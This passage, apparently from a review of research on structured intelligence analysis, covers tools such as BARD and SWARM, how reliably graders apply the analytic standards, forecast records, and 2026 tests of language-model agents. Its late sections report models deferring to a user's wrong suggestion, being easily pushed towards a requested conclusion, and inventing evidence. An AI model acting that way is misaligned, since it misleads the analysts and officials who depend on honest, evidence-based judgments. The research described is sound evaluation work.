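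IARPA planned an independent test of all four, but it produced no usable data. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Individuals vs. BARD* that the volunteers received little compensation and so many dropped out that the testers stopped early. The volunteers had also chosen which system to use after watching short promotional videos, so even complete results might have reflected differences between the groups of volunteers. The remaining evidence comes from the teams' tests of their own products.

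*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes a training problem for its software in which a swimmer has failed a drug test. About 1% of swimmers take banned drugs, and the test is positive for 95% of those who do and 2% of those who don't. After one positive sample, the probability that she cheated is 32%. After a second it is 96%. Then her doctor confirms that she was taking a permitted medicine, which makes the test positive for 10% of innocent athletes and 98% of cheats. Each positive sample now multiplies the odds that she cheated by 9.8 instead of 47.5, and the probability falls to 49%. People often fail to lower their estimate enough when another cause explains the evidence. A Bayesian network makes this adjustment automatically, provided that someone has drawn an arrow from the medicine to the test result.

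Each member of a BARD group first works alone, choosing the variables, drawing the arrows and entering the probabilities. She sees the others' work on a step only after publishing her own, usually under a pseudonym, so that she forms her own view before confident colleagues can influence her. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous opinions and revise them after seeing what others think. A facilitator then puts together a group answer, and the program drafts sentences that explain the network for the written report.

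Korb and colleagues tested BARD on 256 paid participants, recruited mainly through Monash's social media pages and student organisations. They randomly assigned 198 to use BARD in 25 teams of six to nine, and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Those working alone also had lessons in calculating probabilities by counting cases. Over five weeks, everyone worked on three problems, two of which had two parts. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for noticing particular facts, such as one source being more reliable than another.

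| Problem | Points available | Average for BARD teams | Average for individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 18 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 16 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

To compare results across problems, researchers calculate an effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. An effect size of 1 means the average user of the new method does better than about 84% of the comparison group. Korb and colleagues used the standard deviation of the people working alone as the spread, which gives effect sizes of 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 for the three problems. IARPA had asked for 0.25 in the first phase of CREATE and 1.0 by the end.

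About half the participants in each group dropped out before the end. Markers could often recognise a BARD report by its layout, so the researchers disguised 30 reports to look as if they came from the other group. This made no detectable difference to the marks.

The bigger problem is that the trial compared teams with individuals. Five people can catch each other's mistakes without special software, and the researchers never tested teams who had only Google's tools. They think such teams were highly unlikely to beat BARD on these problems, but if the difference were smaller, the software would deserve less credit.

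An earlier trial avoided this problem. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* compared 29 people who used BARD alone with 30 who had ordinary office software and general advice on reasoning. The BARD users earned 48% of the points and the others 32%, an effect size of 0.8. The effect in the team trial was twice as large because the comparison group earned only 17%. The BARD teams earned 41%, less than the people who had used BARD alone. Korb and colleagues nevertheless take the larger effect as some evidence that working in groups helps. They suggest that scores were higher in the earlier trial because its participants were more able, worked in a laboratory and could earn bonuses for good answers.

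In *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues give more direct evidence that seeing other people's work helps. Participants drew a network for each of two problems, rated six networks by other people, and could then revise their own. Both the revised networks and the highest-rated ones were better than the first attempts. Rating also seemed quicker and easier than revising, so a busy group might do well just by voting on its members' drafts.

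All the problems in the team trial suited Bayesian networks, and the instructions supplied the probabilities. An analyst who has to guess how often armies take blood trucks on exercises would benefit less from BARD, because the program would combine her guesses correctly without making them more accurate. Korb and colleagues say the next experiments should make participants estimate the probabilities themselves.

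### The other CREATE teams

The only large CREATE result from working analysts concerns the SWARM platform. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports that analysts wrote using their organisations' usual methods and tools. The platform reports were better reasoned, with an effect size of 1.37. SWARM has its own structured technique, called Contending Analyses, and also lets strangers work together under pseudonyms. According to Pursuit's *Crowdsourcing security intelligence*, the team thought the right mix of individual work and collaboration explained the platform's success. The result can't show how much each of these features contributed.

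The University of Melbourne says that SWARM was the only one of the four projects to be offered further funding. CREATE ended in February 2020. That spring about 100 Australian researchers used SWARM to write a report for the government on relaxing Covid restrictions, and IARPA cites this as an example of the programme's value. The researchers finished in three weeks, so the platform can support a large group working quickly, but no second group wrote the same report without it for comparison.

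The Syracuse team tested TRACE on Americans with university degrees, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Some reasoned without help, some followed a technique with a fixed order of steps, and some used TRACE, which lets people do the steps in any order. TRACE users produced the best reasoning. This fits Kang and Stasko's observation that student teams moved back and forth between collecting, analysing and writing. The result also suggests that some of the poor results for ACH may come from making people follow eight steps in sequence.

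The SWARM and TRACE trials measured the quality of reasoning, not whether the conclusions were right. Heuer preferred this measure for ACH too, because an analyst can reason well from the available information and still be wrong. But *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* lists the idea that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments among the untested assumptions behind the American analytic standards.

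Another of those assumptions is that people can apply the standards consistently, but two controlled experiments in the same paper showed limits on how reliably they do. In *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, van Gelder (2019) reports that his SWARM team got reasonably reliable grades by combining three people's independent ratings. He adds that outsiders don't know how reliable the official method is when the agencies use it on real reports.

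### Source grades and argument maps

Evidence tracking depends on analysts agreeing on what a grade means. In 1975 the psychologist Michael Samet published an experiment in which US Army intelligence officers assigned probabilities to reports graded by the letter-and-number system. The officers differed widely over what the same grade meant. They also did not treat the letter and the number as independent, although the system is meant to keep them separate.

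Such differences can change a conclusion. Suppose two readers both start with a 33% probability that Ostrel will attack and then see the informant's report, which the analyst has graded C3. One reader thinks a C3 report is right 60% of the time and multiplies the odds by 1.5, which gives 43%. The other thinks it is right 80% of the time and multiplies them by 4, which gives 67%. They could agree about everything else and still advise the minister differently, and the grade in the file would not show why.

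The tests of argument mapping have used students. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied undergraduates who mapped arguments from philosophy papers in a 12-week seminar and received weekly comments on their work. They improved more than other students on the logical reasoning questions of the American law school entrance test. Students were not assigned to the seminar at random, so those who took it may have been more eager to improve. Some of the gain may also have come from the weekly comments. Korb and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis of earlier studies, which found that, at best, a one-semester course with argument mapping raised critical thinking scores by about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did.

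These studies tested whether months of mapping make people better at reasoning in general, but an analyst needs to know whether a map of her current problem helps her reach a better answer and correct that answer when a source turns out to be bad. Researchers could test this by giving analysts the Ostrel reports, having half draw a map and half keep a list, and then telling everyone that the informant is a fabricator. Analysts who had dismissed the officer's phone call because of the informant should then reconsider it, and the researchers could count how many in each group do.

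## Surveys of analysts and reviews of finished reports

Most of the experiments on structured techniques used invented problems, and many used students. Surveys of analysts and reviews of finished reports cover working analysts and real intelligence. They can show how often analysts use the techniques, whether reports meet the official standards and whether forecasts come true, but not whether a technique caused a good result, because analysts and their managers decide when to use one and may save it for certain topics or for their best teams.

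### Who uses the techniques

Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, surveyed 80 analysts at one American intelligence agency and interviewed 15 of them afterwards. One in three said they never used structured techniques. Analysts who dislike the techniques may be less willing to answer a questionnaire about them, so the true share could be higher.

Analysts who had received training were more likely to use the techniques, with a link of 0.41 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). The link between believing the techniques were valuable and using them was weaker, at 0.23. Training may persuade analysts to use the techniques, or analysts who already like them may sign up for courses.

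Coulthart found no detectable link between time pressure and use of the techniques, though a sample of 80 people is too small to rule out a modest effect. The result is surprising because analysts usually give lack of time as their reason for not using them. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (RAND, 2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce report that nearly everyone they interviewed said many analysts found the techniques too slow, especially for reports due the same day. Supporters replied that a technique used early saves time later, when colleagues have to agree on the text.

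A more recent survey was even smaller and took place at one American "fusion centre", where police and intelligence agencies share information. Coulthart, who co-wrote it, summarised the finding as "most analysts think SATs are useful...just not for them".

Analysts are more enthusiastic about the official standards. Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022), in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, asked 108 intelligence professionals how strongly they supported the standards in Directive 203 and how well their organisations followed them. Support was high for every standard, and most respondents thought their organisations complied. But those who were happier in their jobs and more committed to their employer rated its compliance higher. Loyal staff may overlook lapses, or a well-run organisation may both follow the standards and keep its staff happy. Checking the reports themselves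 against the standards would help show which explanation is right.

### A favourable review of ACH

Coulthart also reviewed the research on the twelve techniques in the American *Tradecraft Primer*. According to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, he found 45 studies for the version published in 2017, and they covered only six of the twelve. Three techniques had credible studies behind them, and only one of those had worked consistently in experiments. In his 2015 dissertation, he identified ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy as the three with moderate to strong support.

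Mandel and his co-authors rejected the favourable rating of ACH because the early studies were small and badly controlled. Coulthart's review also came out a year before the tribe experiment, in which ACH did not improve accuracy.

Coulthart concluded that weighing evidence matters more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. The finding counts against ACH as Heuer designed it, because the method ranks hypotheses only by the evidence against them.

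Brainstorming and devil's advocacy have problems too. Agencies often brainstorm face to face, but Coulthart found that people think of fewer new ideas that way. Artner and colleagues cite research in which a devil's advocate did not make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in their existing view. Coulthart found that conflict tends to improve analysis, so real disagreement may help where an assigned advocate doesn't.

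### Reports with and without a technique

For their pilot study, Artner and colleagues read 63 finished reports and looked for signs of structured techniques:

| Reports | Number | With a technique | Techniques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long CIA assessments posted in two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), assumptions check, indicators, two teams arguing opposite cases |
| National Intelligence Council papers posted in July 2014, without short memos | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), a "what if" exercise, indicators |
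| Random sample of CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 on four issues | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

Of the 63 reports, 18 (29%) openly used a technique, and none of those used ACH. Some analysts may have filled in an ACH matrix without mentioning it. The researchers thought unmentioned use of any technique was unlikely in most of the CIA assessments, because nearly all of them included a note on the analysts' methods.

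The researchers then assessed the reports against the standards in the 2007 version of Directive 203. They gave no numerical scores and did not check whether the reports' judgments were accurate. Reports with and without a technique did about equally well on most standards. Few reports in either group consistently described how reliable their sources were, which is hard to reconcile with the high compliance that intelligence professionals later reported in the survey by Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin.

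Reports that used a technique were somewhat better at logical argument and at separating assumptions from judgments. They were most clearly better at considering alternatives. Reports that used none tended to describe one future in which current trends continued. One National Intelligence Council memo depended on an assumption that the researchers thought was open to challenge, and they wanted to see what would follow if the assumption was wrong.

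This advantage is partly built into the comparison, because a team that writes three scenarios has by definition considered alternatives, even if the scenarios are poor. The researchers complained that most of the scenario papers in the 2013 sample did not explain how the analysts arrived at the scenarios, and that the signs meant to show which one was coming true were often too vague to observe. They also write that no report without a technique offered alternative hypotheses, though they had earlier noted that some of the council's papers without one briefly discussed alternative outcomes.

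The reports also differed in subject. All those that used a technique dealt mainly with mysteries, such as a country's future stability, where an analyst would naturally describe several outcomes, while some of the others dealt with puzzles. The reviewers knew which reports had used a technique, and one reviewer, James Bruce, had co-edited a 2014 book with a chapter by Heuer and Pherson on the techniques. The reviewers present the study as a trial of the approach and do not claim that its results apply to all American intelligence.

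Scenarios appeared in 10 of the 18 reports. In two experiments that Philip Tetlock described in 2005, writing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson answered that agencies use scenarios to prepare officials for several futures, not to predict one. That is a fair reply if the report doesn't give the scenarios probabilities, but analysts disagree about whether it should give them.

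### Whether reviewers agree

American agencies grade their own reports regularly. Riehle (2025) describes the procedure in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, drawing partly on his own career in US intelligence. Each year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence takes a random sample of reports from all the agencies. Two graders separately score each report from 0 to 3 on the standards, then agree on a grade, which a third person checks. The Defense Intelligence Agency has a similar system and chooses graders from outside the division that wrote the report.

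In 2010 the head of analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency said the agency's grades had steadily improved. Its reports may have become better, or its analysts may have learned what graders look for. Van Gelder warned that a tired or bored grader may tick boxes without judging the quality of the reasoning.

Grades mean little if they depend on who gives them. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Alexandru Marcoci and two co-authors tested whether different graders agree, using a simplified version of the official rating scale that covered eight of the nine standards. People testing the SWARM platform had written the reports as answers to invented reasoning problems. The graders were London postgraduates who were used to marking schemes but had never seen this one.

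In the first experiment, 41 students had half an hour to study the scale. Each of 27 reports was graded by three of them. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that runs from 0, when the scores are no more consistent than chance, to 1, when they are perfectly consistent. The coefficient was 0.29 for the simple sum of the eight ratings. These totals also correlated only weakly (0.29) with the scores of experienced evaluators who knew the problems well.

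In the second experiment, 36 new students spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on grades for a practice report. Each then graded another report alone. Agreement rose to 0.61, and so did the correlation with the experienced evaluators.

The training probably helped, but by less than the experiment suggests. The researchers had picked the 13 reports that produced the least agreement the first time. Some of that disagreement must have been due to chance, so agreement would probably have risen the second time without any training. The students who graded the same report had also practised together, and may have learned to interpret the scale as one another did instead of as officially defined. With so few reports, 0.61 is compatible with anything from no agreement to very good agreement.

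Training improved graders' agreement on how well a report expressed uncertainty and dealt with alternatives. It did not improve their agreement on the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments or the logic of the argument, which matter at least as much. The researchers concluded that more than one person should grade each report.

The rule for combining the ratings also matters. The researchers tried a second rule, which gave more weight to evidence and reasoning and sorted reports into five grades. Adding the ratings would give a report 22 points out of 24 if it was "excellent" on seven standards but "fair" on alternatives, while the second rule would give it the lowest grade. In the first experiment, agreement under the second rule was zero.

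### The CIA's retractions

On 20 February 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the agency to retract or substantially revise 19 reports. According to the CIA (2026), they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had picked them out after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review led by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, reached the same conclusion as the board.

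The agency published redacted versions of three reports: one from 2021 on women's role in recruiting for violent white extremist groups, one from 2015 on the pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and one from 2020 on the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

This review held finished reports to the same standards that the regular graders use, but with fewer safeguards. The graders get a random sample, so their results are some evidence about reports in general. The board selected reports it considered biased, so one can infer little about how common bias is from its 19 out of hundreds without knowing what it looked for. In its announcement, the CIA did not give a score for any report or name the standard that each one broke. It said that the three published reports departed from "the President's expectations" of independence from any audience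 or agenda.

Critics of such a review can reasonably ask whether presidential appointees are well placed to judge which reports are political. This does not show that the board was wrong, since a report can be biased no matter who complains about it. Outsiders could test the board's judgment of the three published reports by mixing them with others from the same years and giving them all to trained graders who don't know which ones the CIA retracted. They can't do this for the 16 unpublished reports.

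### Forecasts compared with what happened

The official graders leave out accuracy because it is hard to judge. Riehle describes an early attempt to measure it by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which in 1951 checked 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. It found that 25 had proved correct, 3 were wrong and 8 were "not yet proved incorrect". The count could not include events the committee had failed to foresee, such as the Berlin blockade and the North Korean invasion of the South. The committee also admitted wording some judgments so vaguely that they left it a wide margin of error.

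Agencies hope that following the standards will make forecasts more accurate. Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide tested this in the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025), using 105 assessments that Dutch military analysts wrote during their qualification training between 2018 and 2023. They graded each assessment on the American scale and compared it with the outcome. Successful predictions came from more rigorous assessments than failed ones did, but rigour was only weakly linked to how close the stated probabilities came to the outcomes. Assessments that gave a 50–50 chance, which give an official almost no information, were also less rigorous than successful predictions. The study doesn't show that rigour made the forecasts more accurate, because some trainees may have been better at both following the standards and forecasting.

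The largest of these records comes from Canada. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from a strategic intelligence unit whose analysts gave numerical probabilities. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts were better at it than junior ones. Unlike the Dutch trainees, the Canadian analysts seldom gave probabilities near 50%.

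The Canadian analysts' main error was underconfidence. If an analyst is underconfident, more than 80% of the events she calls 80% likely happen. The Canadian analysts were most underconfident on the harder questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. They may have feared blame for a confident mistake more than they valued credit for a confident success.

Methods designed to curb overconfidence, such as the premortem, can make an underconfident analyst's forecasts worse. Suppose that 95% of the events an analyst calls 80% likely actually happen. Her average Brier score on them is 0.07. If a premortem makes her more doubtful and she says 70% next time, her score worsens to 0.11. If she had said 95%, it would have improved to about 0.05. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* summarises a warning by Welton Chang and colleagues that nobody has ruled out the possibility that techniques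 for reducing overconfidence produce underconfidence instead.

The estimate of Iraq's weapons shows that analysts can also be badly overconfident. Confident mistakes are far more likely to lead to inquiries than timid forecasts that turn out right, so agencies that design their training around inquiries will tend to teach caution. The Canadian unit could tell whether its analysts were overconfident or underconfident because it had recorded their probabilities. Other agencies would need similar records before deciding whether their analysts should be more or less confident. The answer may differ between routine forecasts and judgments that rest on one unexamined source.

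## Tests of AI systems that build and weigh hypotheses on their own

Few agencies have records like the Canadian unit's, because analysts take years to make a thousand forecasts. A computer program can work through a thousand invented cases in a day, and researchers can then change one detail and run them all again. This lets them test machines more thoroughly than anyone has tested analysts. But most of the test documents are short and clean, and outside researchers can't use secret ones, so a good result may not hold for an analyst's real files.

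### Early models and invented plots

IARPA, the research agency behind the forecasting tournament, funded the ICArUS programme in the early 2010s to build computer models of sensemaking based on how the brain works. People and models saw the same information about invented attacks and estimated which group was responsible. IARPA wanted to understand human sensemaking, so a model did well if it matched people's judgments, including their biases.

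Researchers need cases with known answers to test whether a machine is right. Teachers of analysis and organisers of software contests have long written sets of fictional reports with a hidden plot. The writer knows which facts matter and which hypotheses they support, so she can mark the answers.

### Extracting and connecting facts

In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) tested GPT-4 on ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can read documents and write analyses. In one version of the test, it produced hypotheses straight from the documents, and in the other it followed a fixed series of steps. They compared its results with those of untrained people who had worked on the task online for an earlier study. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and newer models have long since surpassed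 it, so the scores are out of date.

| Items from the answer key | Online workers | GPT-4, all at once | GPT-4, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts found | 17 | 6 | 9 |
| Facts found in full detail | 17 | 0 | 5 |
| Hypotheses found, out of 15 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Hypotheses found in full detail | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The answer key records that Erica Hahn deposited cheques drawn on a numbered account that Atticus Lincoln held at a named bank in Virginia. One of the answers said only that she "has financial ties" to him. Both lead to the same hypothesis, but only the answer key identifies a bank account that an investigator can look up.

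Li and colleagues counted only matches with the answer key, so a system that proposed fifty wrong hypotheses along with ten right ones would have scored as well as one that proposed just the ten. They suggest that people gather the facts and the model then combine them, but this is a guess, because they tested only one old model on one small set of documents.

Facts also have to be connected, often across several documents. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this in November on ten newer models working as agents that could search a collection and open documents by themselves. The researchers generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents. The names were new, so the models could not rely on remembered facts.

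One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The first document says that the curator came from an observatory's delegation, and the second says that Dagny Hollman led the delegation and was the curator. The third says that she set up an organisation in Harrowgate in 1951, and the fourth names it as Cobalt Laboratories. Other documents link the organising committee to a different company, which is irrelevant to the answer.

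The researchers started some agents with a record of ten searches along this dead end and others with ten irrelevant searches of the same length, then checked whether each agent switched to a useful line of search. Eight of the nine models they could test this way switched less often after the dead end. For seven of these, the difference was between 4 and 17 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched 87% of the time after the irrelevant searches and 23.5% after the dead end. Describing the earlier work as someone else's made no detectable difference. An analyst who gives an agent her notes from a failed search may therefore make the agent more likely to repeat the failure.

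### Proposing hypotheses

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced HypoArena, a test of whether models can propose good hypotheses. Of its 988 cases, 625 come from biomedicine, machine learning and social science, and 363 from financial analysis, computer failures and accident investigation. The accident cases, drawn from official American reports on transport and chemical accidents, are the closest to intelligence work.

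Investigators write an accident report after reaching a conclusion, so a model that read the report would only have to repeat that conclusion. The researchers therefore used one AI program to rewrite each source as it might have looked before anyone knew the answer. For accidents, the program kept times, instrument readings, maintenance records and alarms, and removed the official cause and any wording about what "caused" or "contributed to" the accident. For scientific papers, it combined the background with earlier research, using only material that predated the paper. A second program checked whether the text revealed the hidden hypothesis and whether it contained enough information to support it. If the text failed either check, the first program tried again.

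Experts checked 60 cases from three fields and passed 92% of them, though only 80% in biomedicine. They checked no accident cases, so it is less certain that those texts hide the answer.

The 15 models then had to propose hypotheses and say what supported each one or how to test it. They gave one hypothesis in the scientific fields and as many as they liked in the other three. An AI model judged the hypotheses of two models at a time, since the task has no single right answer. It considered how well the hypotheses fitted the facts, whether they went beyond the obvious, how good the supporting evidence was, and, for lists, whether they covered different possibilities. The judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, to cancel any preference for whichever came first. The researchers turned the results into chess-style ratings.

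Comparing answers in pairs separated the models far better than scoring each answer from 1 to 5. In the scientific fields, 95% to 98% of those scores were 4 or higher. Graders at the American agencies might also find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to score each one.

To check the judge, experts in three fields repeated 1,500 of its comparisons. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.90 overall, 0.97 in finance and 0.53 in biomedicine. In biomedicine, the experts and the judge ordered about three-quarters of model pairs the same way. A second AI judge produced much the same ranking as the first but agreed with it on only 66% of individual comparisons. HypoArena is therefore a reasonable way to rank models, but an agency should not trust a single verdict on one report.

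The researchers also gave each model a library of 12 structured techniques from Heuer and Pherson's handbook, including ACH, and let it choose which to use and in what order. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model without the techniques, gained 88 points, and its share of wins rose from 12% to 21%. But Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost nearly 60 points, and its share fell from 72% to 57%.

These two models fit the suggestion that structured techniques help weak reasoners and hinder strong ones, but the other 13 don't. Across all 15 models, the correlation between strength and benefit was only −0.10, and the average change was almost exactly zero.

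The pattern is clearer in the ratings for separate fields. In finance, computer failures and accidents, 11 of the 15 models had higher ratings with the techniques, and the average gain across all 15 was 25 points. In the scientific fields, 12 had lower ratings, and the average loss was also 25 points. Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from science. One likely reason is that techniques such as brainstorming and ACH produce more possibilities, which helps more when a model can list them than when it has to submit a single hypothesis.

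Zhong and colleagues describe a related failure, which they call candidate compression. In the logs, they found that some models used the techniques to work out several plausible explanations, then left most of them out of the final answer. They suggest this as a possible cause of the losses but did not measure how often it happened. Human analysts can make the same mistake, and Heuer's seventh step is meant to prevent it by having them report how likely every hypothesis is.

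The gains in the other three fields don't prove that the techniques lead to the truth. The judge rewarded lists that covered different possibilities, and most of the techniques are designed to produce such lists. Artner and colleagues' comparison of finished reports had the same weakness. Each model also chose its own mix of techniques, so the results can't show what ACH contributed.

HypoArena does not test whether a model's list of hypotheses includes the true cause. The researchers entered the source documents' own hypotheses as an anonymous competitor, and the two judges placed it fourth and seventh out of 16. This may be fair, since a good list of possibilities can look better than the one investigators later settled on. But an intelligence agency mostly wants to know whether the list included the right answer. The researchers could check this with the same data by counting how often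 each model's list included the official cause of the accident.

### Weighing the evidence

The evidence on how AI systems weigh hypotheses is newer and less favourable than the evidence on how they build them. Several tests from 2026 show that the order of the evidence can change a model's answer. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a model could reach different estimates when given the same observations in different orders, whereas a standard statistical method always reached the same one. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 favoured earlier items in all ten versions of a test, but about five times as strongly in one version as in another.

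*Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that some of language models' preference for early information is unavoidable. Most models process text so that each word can draw only on the words before it. The paper derives the preference from this design and shows that removing it exactly would take an impractical amount of computing. Trying every order of ten reports, for example, would take 3,628,800 runs. Four reports have only 24 orders, so an analyst could run them all, or a sample of the orders for a longer list, and see how much the answer changes.

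How much the order of documents affects a model's answer depends on how the model gets its evidence. In one of Xiao and Yu's tests, an agent had to name the director of a fictional symposium. Its first search always returned one document that named the right person, one that named the wrong person, and one that named neither. When the researchers put the wrong document ahead of the right one, nine of the ten models gave the wrong name more often, by between 8 and 66 percentage points. Too many of the tenth model's answers were missing to tell. When the researchers instead gave the models all the relevant documents at the start, order made no detectable difference to nine of the ten.

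The agents could use their tools only three times, enough for one search and two documents. An agent that read both documents had one witness on each side, so the best answer was that it could not tell. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of its trials and was least affected by the order of the documents. Claude Opus 5 declined in only 3%. When the wrong document came first, it did not open the other one in 142 of 200 trials, and it gave the wrong name in 43% of those 142. It never gave the wrong name in the 58 trials in which it opened the right document. Heuer called stopping early like this satisficing, and the remedy is to read the second document. MiniMax M2.5 usually read the right document but still gave the wrong name two times in three.

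Xiao and Yu tested confirmation bias by adding a sentence to the question, in which the user said that she believed the answer was a certain person, but wasn't sure, and asked the agent to check. The person she named was the wrong one. They could then see at which step the agent lost the evidence against her suggestion:

| Model | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Where the agent went wrong |
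| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | Its searches did not find the evidence against |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Its searches did not find the evidence against |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | It found the evidence but often did not open it |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | It opened the evidence and still gave the wrong answer |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | It opened the evidence and still gave the wrong answer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | It opened the evidence and still gave the wrong answer |
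| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | none detected | |

The first two kinds of error are failures to seek evidence, and the third is a failure to weigh it. Nickerson's definition of confirmation bias covers both failures, but they need different remedies. The researchers told some agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, which is close to Heuer's advice. Qwen3-Next then opened such evidence more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5 gained 30 points, although it opened hardly any more of this evidence than before. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of it but became 10.5 points less accurate.

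Part of the effect may come from the search tool, which matched keywords. An agent that searched for the name the user suggested would get documents about that person, whatever it was trying to prove. The agents may also have been deferring to the user. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on data analysis and found that the models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push towards a different conclusion. This matters to an agency because an official who wants a particular answer may get it more easily from such a model than from an analyst.

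Xiao and Yu's agents had to state their confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, but the researchers did not score it. The minister in the Ostrel case needs a probability he can rely on. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked for a probability after every piece of evidence. They built 96,000 cases from published biology, each with a hypothesis such as "this drug makes this gene less active in this kind of cancer cell". The model saw up to 16 results from related experiments on other drugs, genes or cells. The researchers withheld the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, which gave them the correct answer.

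Half of the hypotheses were true, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that. They could still partly distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. Given one of each, Opus 5 would give the true one the higher probability about 75% of the time. But both models' probabilities were generally too low. Telling them to start from 50% helped a little but made them worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards worked better, as it did for the analysts in the tribe experiment, but it requires a set of cases with known answers.

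The models also revised their probabilities too much. The researchers compared the size of each change in a model's probability with how much the odds of being right had really changed. For example, a model might read the informant's report and multiply the odds of an attack by 4, which raises the probability from 33% to 67%. If its changes are typically twice as large as they should be on a logarithmic scale, it should have multiplied the odds by only 2 and stopped at 50%. Every model in the study overreacted, and the worst made changes about eight times too large. Karvetski and Mandel's volunteers did the opposite, revising their probabilities much less than their own figures implied. The two studies measured this differently, but they suggest that an agency can't assume a machine will err in the same direction as its staff.

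Igoe and colleagues then trained three versions of a smaller open model on cases with known answers. They rewarded two versions for good Brier scores and trained the third on cross-entropy, another measure that penalises probabilities far from the truth. The cross-entropy version had the best Brier score, 0.177, but one of the versions trained on Brier scores came closest to changing its probabilities by the right amount. Training also helped in choosing which experiment to look at next, but only when a program used the trained model to calculate how much each possible result would reduce the uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way gave about two and a half times as much information as the one the best untrained model picked when asked directly. This method estimates how diagnostic evidence will be before anyone collects it, which could help an analyst who has only one satellite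 pass.

Intelligence agencies would struggle to copy the method. The researchers had 32,000 training cases in each field of biology, while the Canadian unit's record contains 1,514 forecasts. Training on another subject would not be enough either. When the researchers trained a version on two of the fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities were still roughly calibrated, but it was much worse at telling which hypotheses were true.

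### Invented evidence

All of these tests gave the models real or planted evidence to weigh. Models can also make up evidence, so people who build automated systems have to guard against it. Robin Dimyanoglu, who writes a blog on security intelligence, built a team of AI agents over a weekend to carry out structured analysis. *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026) describes a chain of six roles. One agent interviewed the customer, one planned what to collect, one collected it, one chose the techniques, a group of agents applied them, and the last wrote the report.

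The planner gave every source a trust score that stayed with the information to the end. The collector had to copy its findings word for word and never saw the question, so it could not look for a particular answer. Despite these sensible precautions, Dimyanoglu judged that the system didn't work, and answered the question in the post's title with "apparently not". This was one person's weekend project with no comparison group, and a better-built system might not have failed. The copying rule was only an instruction, which a model may not follow. A separate program that searched each source for the quoted words would catch any quotation that wasn't there.

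Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, measured a closely related habit, answering when one doesn't know. It wrote 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and its scoring penalises wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, with partial answers and refusals making up the rest. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 50% gives 10 wrong answers and 10 partial answers or refusals.

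The company published these rates in the autumn of 2026, in its announcements about GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra. The "effort" setting controls how much computing a model uses to reason before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Announced | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | maximum | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | maximum | September | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | October | 50% |
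| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | October | 4% |
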